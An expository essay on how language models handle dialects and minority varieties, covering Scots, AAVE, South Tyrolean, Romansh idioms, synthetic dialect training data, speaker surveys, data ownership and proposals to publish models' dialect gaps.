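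Converting dialect to standard English can also lose meaning. In AAVE, *she be studying* describes a habit, but a program that rewrites it as *she is studying* makes it a statement about this moment.

Speech recognisers can convert dialect into the standard language as they transcribe it. Platzgummer and colleagues describe a project that trained Whisper further on South Tyrolean recordings paired with standard German transcripts. The word error rate fell from 56% to 12%, a much larger drop than further training achieved on the Scottish calls. An archive now uses the model to transcribe and translate old recordings. Most readers of subtitles or archives need standard German, so losing the dialect matters less there.

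### Training on invented dialects

Another approach is to make the model less dependent on standard spelling. In 2022 Noëmi Aepli and Rico Sennrich proposed randomly changing letters in standard training text, which Platzgummer and colleagues list as a way to cope with dialect spelling. Real dialects, however, differ from the standard in regular ways, so a Scots writer who spells *house* as *hoose* will probably spell *mouse* as *moose*.

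Bafna and colleagues imitated this regularity. They took 100,000 sentences in each better-resourced language, with English translations, and invented dialects of that language. A program chose some sounds, word endings and function words at random, picked a similar-sounding replacement for each, and applied it throughout. The Italian *Paul accetta con riluttanza* ("Paul accepts reluctantly") became *Paul acceddu gen riluttanza*. The English translation stayed the same, so the model learned to produce it despite the changes. The invented dialects were set at ten different distances from the standard, and the training text contained no real dialect.

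The table shows the results for varieties on which M2M-100 originally scored below 25. It leaves out the Creoles because word lists existed for only three of them.

| Relatives of | Original BLEU | Random changes | Invented dialects | Replaced function words | Last two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 9.6 | +0.6 | +9.1 | +8.0 | +14.1 |
| Hindi | 12.6 | +0.4 | +5.4 | +12.0 | +13.0 |
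| Turkish | 5.0 | +0.2 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| Indonesian | 10.8 | +0.2 | +1.3 | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| Standard Arabic | 20.2 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +1.3 |

Random changes did almost nothing, so the gains came from the regularity of the changes, not from unfamiliar spelling alone. The combined method more than doubled the scores for language varieties related to Italian and Hindi. Arabic gained little, partly because Arabic writing often doesn't show differences in pronunciation and partly because the test's "dialect" sentences were close to standard Arabic. The method also can't imitate a dialect written in another script.

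Using invented dialects is unlikely to help AAVE as much as Sicilian. The invented dialects keep the standard's word order and sentence structure, but Pan and colleagues' tests suggest that grammar causes many of the errors in AAVE. Current models also start from higher scores, and the gains were smallest where the original score was high. Bafna and colleagues warn that some of the improved translations may still be unusable.

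### Training on real dialect text

An alternative is to train a model on more real dialect data. *DiaLLM* continued the pre-training of three small open models on the International Corpus of English, a collection of matched samples from many countries. The project obtained usable data for 18 varieties, totalling about 20 million tokens. It then trained the models to follow instructions and finally to prefer dialect answers, with Australian, Indian and northern British English as targets.

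Continued pre-training on its own often lowered scores. On a set of language tests converted into AAVE, scores fell from 56 to 50 for Qwen, from 43 to 39 for Llama and from 53 to 42 for Gemma. AAVE was not a target variety, but scores on the standard version of the tests fell as well. After instruction training, Qwen scored 66 in AAVE, well above its original score. Llama and Gemma both scored 44, which was close to Llama's original score but well below Gemma's. The preference stage then changed these scores by less than 2 points.

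The preference stage mainly changed what the models wrote. Training aimed at one variety worked better than general training. People familiar with northern British English found Llama's targeted answers more dialectal in 85% of comparisons, excluding ties. The figure was 71% for Indian English but only 34% for Australian English. Each figure comes from two judges and 50 judgements.

The preference stage used three training methods, and the one that earned the highest reward for dialect features produced the answers that judges found least dialectal. The reward came mainly from a classifier that detects features listed in the eWAVE atlas, which records which features occur in a variety but not when speakers use them. One model meant to produce Indian English wrote "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". Speakers of Indian English do use *am understanding* in this way, but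 adding such forms wherever grammar allows does not guarantee natural Indian English.

### Training on synthetic conversations

Real conversations in dialect are scarce, so *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) adapted SAE conversations between a user and an assistant to generate about 400,000 artificial ones in nine national varieties of English, including Scottish, Irish and Nigerian. Linguists and other native speakers rated how common possible changes in vocabulary, spelling and grammar are, and these ratings determined how often a language model applied each change. For example, British *ring* for *call* was rated common but optional, so the program selected that change 60% of the time. In the Irish version, a *linen closet* becomes a *hot press*.

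The raters' judgments of what is grammatical matched eWAVE for only 34% of features. Some of the disagreement may be particular to these raters, since a few people cannot represent a whole country, but the low match is a reason for caution about every test built from eWAVE's rules.

The raters also judged which features an assistant should use. Depending on the variety, they rejected up to 90% of the atlas's grammatical features. They accepted that people say *I am, like, really tired*, but did not want a chatbot to say it. Other native speakers later compared assistant replies limited to the features approved for assistants with replies that used users' grammar. They preferred the more limited replies in 81% of pairs and those with users' grammar in 4%.

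After training on these conversations, a model chose the reply in the right variety about 90% of the time, up from about 30%. The questions had the same format as the training examples, so real text is a better test. On passages from the International Corpus of English, a trained model identified the variety 58% of the time, up from 39%. In both tests the model chose from a list, so neither measures how well it would write Scottish English in conversation.

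A rule that lets an assistant write *hot press* but not *like* codifies the dialect in a small way. Most users probably want this rule, but a few hired raters made it. People who were taught for years at school that their grammar is unsuitable for writing may simply be applying that lesson to a chatbot.

### Rumantsch Grischun

A system that writes an uncodified variety has to choose among competing forms, and if many people read its output, its choices may become the standard. A chatbot that always wrote *dinnae* would spread that spelling across Scotland, as an early printer might have done, even if no committee had agreed to it.

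Romansh shows how this can happen even when speakers have already settled the question differently. It is a dialect continuum spoken by between 40,000 and 60,000 people in the Swiss canton of Graubünden. It has five regional written standards, called idioms: Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter and Vallader. The oldest, Puter, dates from 1552. In the 1980s the linguist Heinrich Schmid constructed a sixth variety, Rumantsch Grischun, by comparing the idioms and choosing the forms most speakers would understand. "I didn't say that" is *Quei hai jeu buca detg* in Sursilvan, *Quai nun haja dit* in Vallader and *Quai n'hai jau betg ditg* in Rumantsch Grischun.

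The canton and the federal government use Rumantsch Grischun for official publications. An attempt to teach children to read in it instead of in the idioms met heavy resistance. According to *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark* (Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues, 2025), most speakers actively learn only their own idiom and at best understand the common form.

Most of the Romansh on the web, however, is in Rumantsch Grischun, so language models have learned mostly from that form. Vamvas and colleagues had professionals translate the same German texts into all six forms, then compared these with translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they asked Gemini for Sutsilvan, its output was closer to the Rumantsch Grischun reference (a chrF score of 56.7) than to the Sutsilvan one (43.7). Newer versions of Gemini make this mistake less often but still favour Rumantsch Grischun, although Google probably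 never set out to promote it.

The same group, from the University of Zurich and the Romansh umbrella organisation Lia Rumantscha, then built a translation system that keeps the six forms apart. *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making extra training pairs. In the first, Gemini translated German text into Romansh. In the second, it translated 140 million tokens of human-written Romansh, mostly news, schoolbooks and web pages, into German. With the second method, Gemini's mistakes are in the German that the new system reads, and the system learns to write from human Romansh.

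The table gives BLEU scores for translation from German. BLEU is fairer here than in Scots, because each form has an official spelling.

| Form | Gemini 3 Pro | No extra pairs | Gemini's Romansh | Human Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun | 45.3 | 35.9 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
| Sursilvan | 37.1 | 29.4 | 30.4 | 44.5 |
| Vallader | 36.1 | 26.0 | 29.4 | 44.6 |
| Puter | 34.7 | 31.0 | 24.6 | 44.9 |
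| Surmiran | 27.1 | 25.3 | 18.5 | 43.0 |
| Sutsilvan | 17.3 | 29.2 | 12.1 | 40.5 |

Training on Romansh text generated by Gemini made the new system worse in the three idioms with the least data. This is clearer evidence than the small Wikipedias provide that machine-written text can damage systems later trained on it. When Gemini was asked for Sutsilvan, one of the Romansh idioms, a detector recognised only 17% of the output as Sutsilvan. When trained on Romansh written by people, the new system beat Gemini 3 Pro in every form of the language, and native speakers in a blind comparison found its output much more fluent. Gemini's translations for all the experiments cost only about $2,400.

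Apertus, an open Swiss language model, took a similar approach. The first version's Romansh data included all six forms, but the synthetic part was labelled "translated from SOURCE LANGUAGE to Rumantsch Grischun", according to *Apertus* (2025). That model mixed the forms up. For the next version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes adding 5,000 pairs for each form, made from human Romansh with the Zurich group's system. In October 2026 the Swiss trade magazine persoenlich.com reported, in *Lia Rumantscha*, that the model's Romansh had clearly improved. The organisation Lia Rumantscha says its translation system contributed to this. It has an interest in saying so, but speakers' ratings of that system make the claim plausible.

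Apertus 1.5's instruction data has about 76,000 examples in Romansh and fewer than 2,700 in Swiss German dialects, which millions of people speak. Romansh has schoolbooks, newspapers, dictionaries and an organisation that gathers texts. Swiss German speakers mostly write standard German in formal settings.

*Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026) notes that users of existing Romansh services must select an idiom before they can translate or check a text, which is a nuisance for anyone who doesn't know which idiom they are reading. This selection works because each idiom has rules to follow. A Scots chatbot could offer a choice of regions, but its developers would still have to settle on spellings within each one, because the Scottish Languages Act gives them no official spelling to follow. The chatbot could also copy the user's own spellings once the user had written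 enough.

Adapting material from a neighbouring variety is riskier. Platzgummer and colleagues worry that developers will adapt Central Kurdish material for Southern Kurdish speakers. Some speakers might then move towards Central Kurdish online, and others might give up using Kurdish online in favour of Persian or Arabic. This is a prediction, but most Southern Kurdish speakers under 50 already know one of those state languages, so switching would be easy.

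### What speakers say they want

In autumn 2023, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues asked 327 speakers of German dialects and Low German which tools they would find useful. Their paper, *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024), is the best-known survey on this question and suggests that many dialect speakers care more about being understood than about being answered in dialect.

| Tool | Would find it useful |
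|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands dialect | 71% |
| Transcription of dialect into standard German | 61% |
| Transcription of dialect into written dialect | 58% |
| Chatbot that understands dialect | 52% |
| Voice assistant that answers in dialect | 48% |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 34% |
| Spelling or grammar checker for dialect | 25% |

About two-thirds of respondents wrote in dialect at least occasionally, mostly in text messages, yet 65% opposed a standard spelling. Some said they wanted their writing to show exactly how people speak in their area, and that a spellchecker would replace it with an arbitrary standard. Low German speakers were more open to a common spelling. Of the Swiss respondents, 87% wanted a voice assistant that understood them.

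The respondents were volunteers, and about a third were active in preserving dialect, so the percentages do not describe German dialect speakers in general. Removing the activists barely changed the order of the tools, though, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Most respondents had also never used the tools they were judging, and some may have changed their minds since.

Other communities want different tools. Blaschke and colleagues cite a survey of 1,224 Alsatian speakers in which more people wanted a spelling checker than did not. The tools most popular with the German respondents happen to require the fewest decisions about what is correct, since a system can learn to recognise *dinnae*, *dinna* and *dinny* without treating any of them as the correct spelling.

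### Who controls the text

Better coverage requires text and recordings from speakers, who may not want to give them to a company. Platzgummer and colleagues argue that communities should keep control of their language data and that local organisations should collect it with explicit consent. The same organisations could test models and report where the models impose the standard language. Platzgummer and colleagues also warn that, under this arrangement, a faction within a community may start to police what counts as authentic speech. The arguments over Scots spelling illustrate this risk.

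Control over data can also conflict with making it available. Platzgummer and colleagues complain that researchers and companies have collected Kurdish data and never released it, so others have to start again. Lia Rumantscha's project offers a possible compromise. It published its synthetic translations and the ratings for others to use, but released the translation model for non-commercial use only, and some of the original texts remained available only for research.

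Most training text comes from the web, where a site's owner decides whether to refuse crawlers. *Apertus 1.5* goes further than the law generally requires by applying these refusals to copies that crawlers made earlier. But someone who posts in dialect on a forum has no separate say, and neither do the dialect's other speakers.

Speakers of small varieties also have less privacy. Sutsilvan had at least 1,000 speakers in 2000, so even without a name, a message in it narrows down the writer's identity far more than a message in German. A system that adapts to users needs to recognise where they come from, and *DiaLLM* warns that others could misuse this ability to infer someone's region or background. Even when Oh and colleagues trained a model only to choose suitable replies, it became 16 to 20 percentage points better at identifying the user's variety. Given how models judge dialect writers,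 asking users which variety they want is safer than guessing.

### Publishing dialect gaps

Platzgummer and colleagues propose that governments require developers to publish their models' dialect gaps, or reward them for doing so. They also want public supercomputers to be used to help train models on neglected varieties, and speakers of those varieties to take part in decisions about them. They suggest that the European Union's AI Act could support legal complaints if a public service used a system that failed to understand citizens' dialects.

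Publishing the gaps is the most practical of these ideas, because buyers can rarely find out how well a commercial model handles a particular dialect. Platzgummer and colleagues would measure the gap between dialects and English. But in the Arabic exam questions described earlier, most of the drop from English to dialect came from using Arabic at all, so a company could shrink the published gap by improving its model's standard Arabic without working on Egyptian or Moroccan. Developers should therefore publish separate scores for English, the standard language and the dialect.

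Platzgummer and colleagues put the cost of one expert-checked test in 29 languages at nearly $80,000, or about $2,800 per language. At that rate, covering the 281 varieties in DialectBench would cost roughly $775,000. The real cost would probably be higher because qualified reviewers are harder to find for small dialects, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

Small tests would also give misleading figures. With 400 questions in each variety and accuracy near 90%, chance alone could shift the measured gap by about 4 points in either direction, which is more than GPT-5.5's gap between SAE and AAVE. Matched questions would reduce this shift somewhat. A company could train its model on published questions, so an independent body would need to keep some questions secret.

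The hardest objection concerns priorities. A council that pays for a dialect chatbot has less money for teachers, and a pupil who masters the standard can use it with employers and courts as well as with software. The Arabic figures also support spending on the standard first, if the two kinds of gap cost about the same to close. In South Tyrol, where most dialect speakers consider their standard German good enough, Platzgummer and colleagues expect people to use it with language technology. The argument is weaker for adults who had little schooling in the standard, because teaching it to children will not help those adults fill in forms now.

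Teaching and technology compete less for money when the teaching is in the variety itself. Human-written Romansh improved the Zurich system so much because teachers, journalists and textbook authors had already produced text in every idiom. For Scots or Southern Kurdish, paying people to write schoolbooks would help pupils now and give developers better text later. Reporting requirements need not take money from schools either, if developers pay for the tests.
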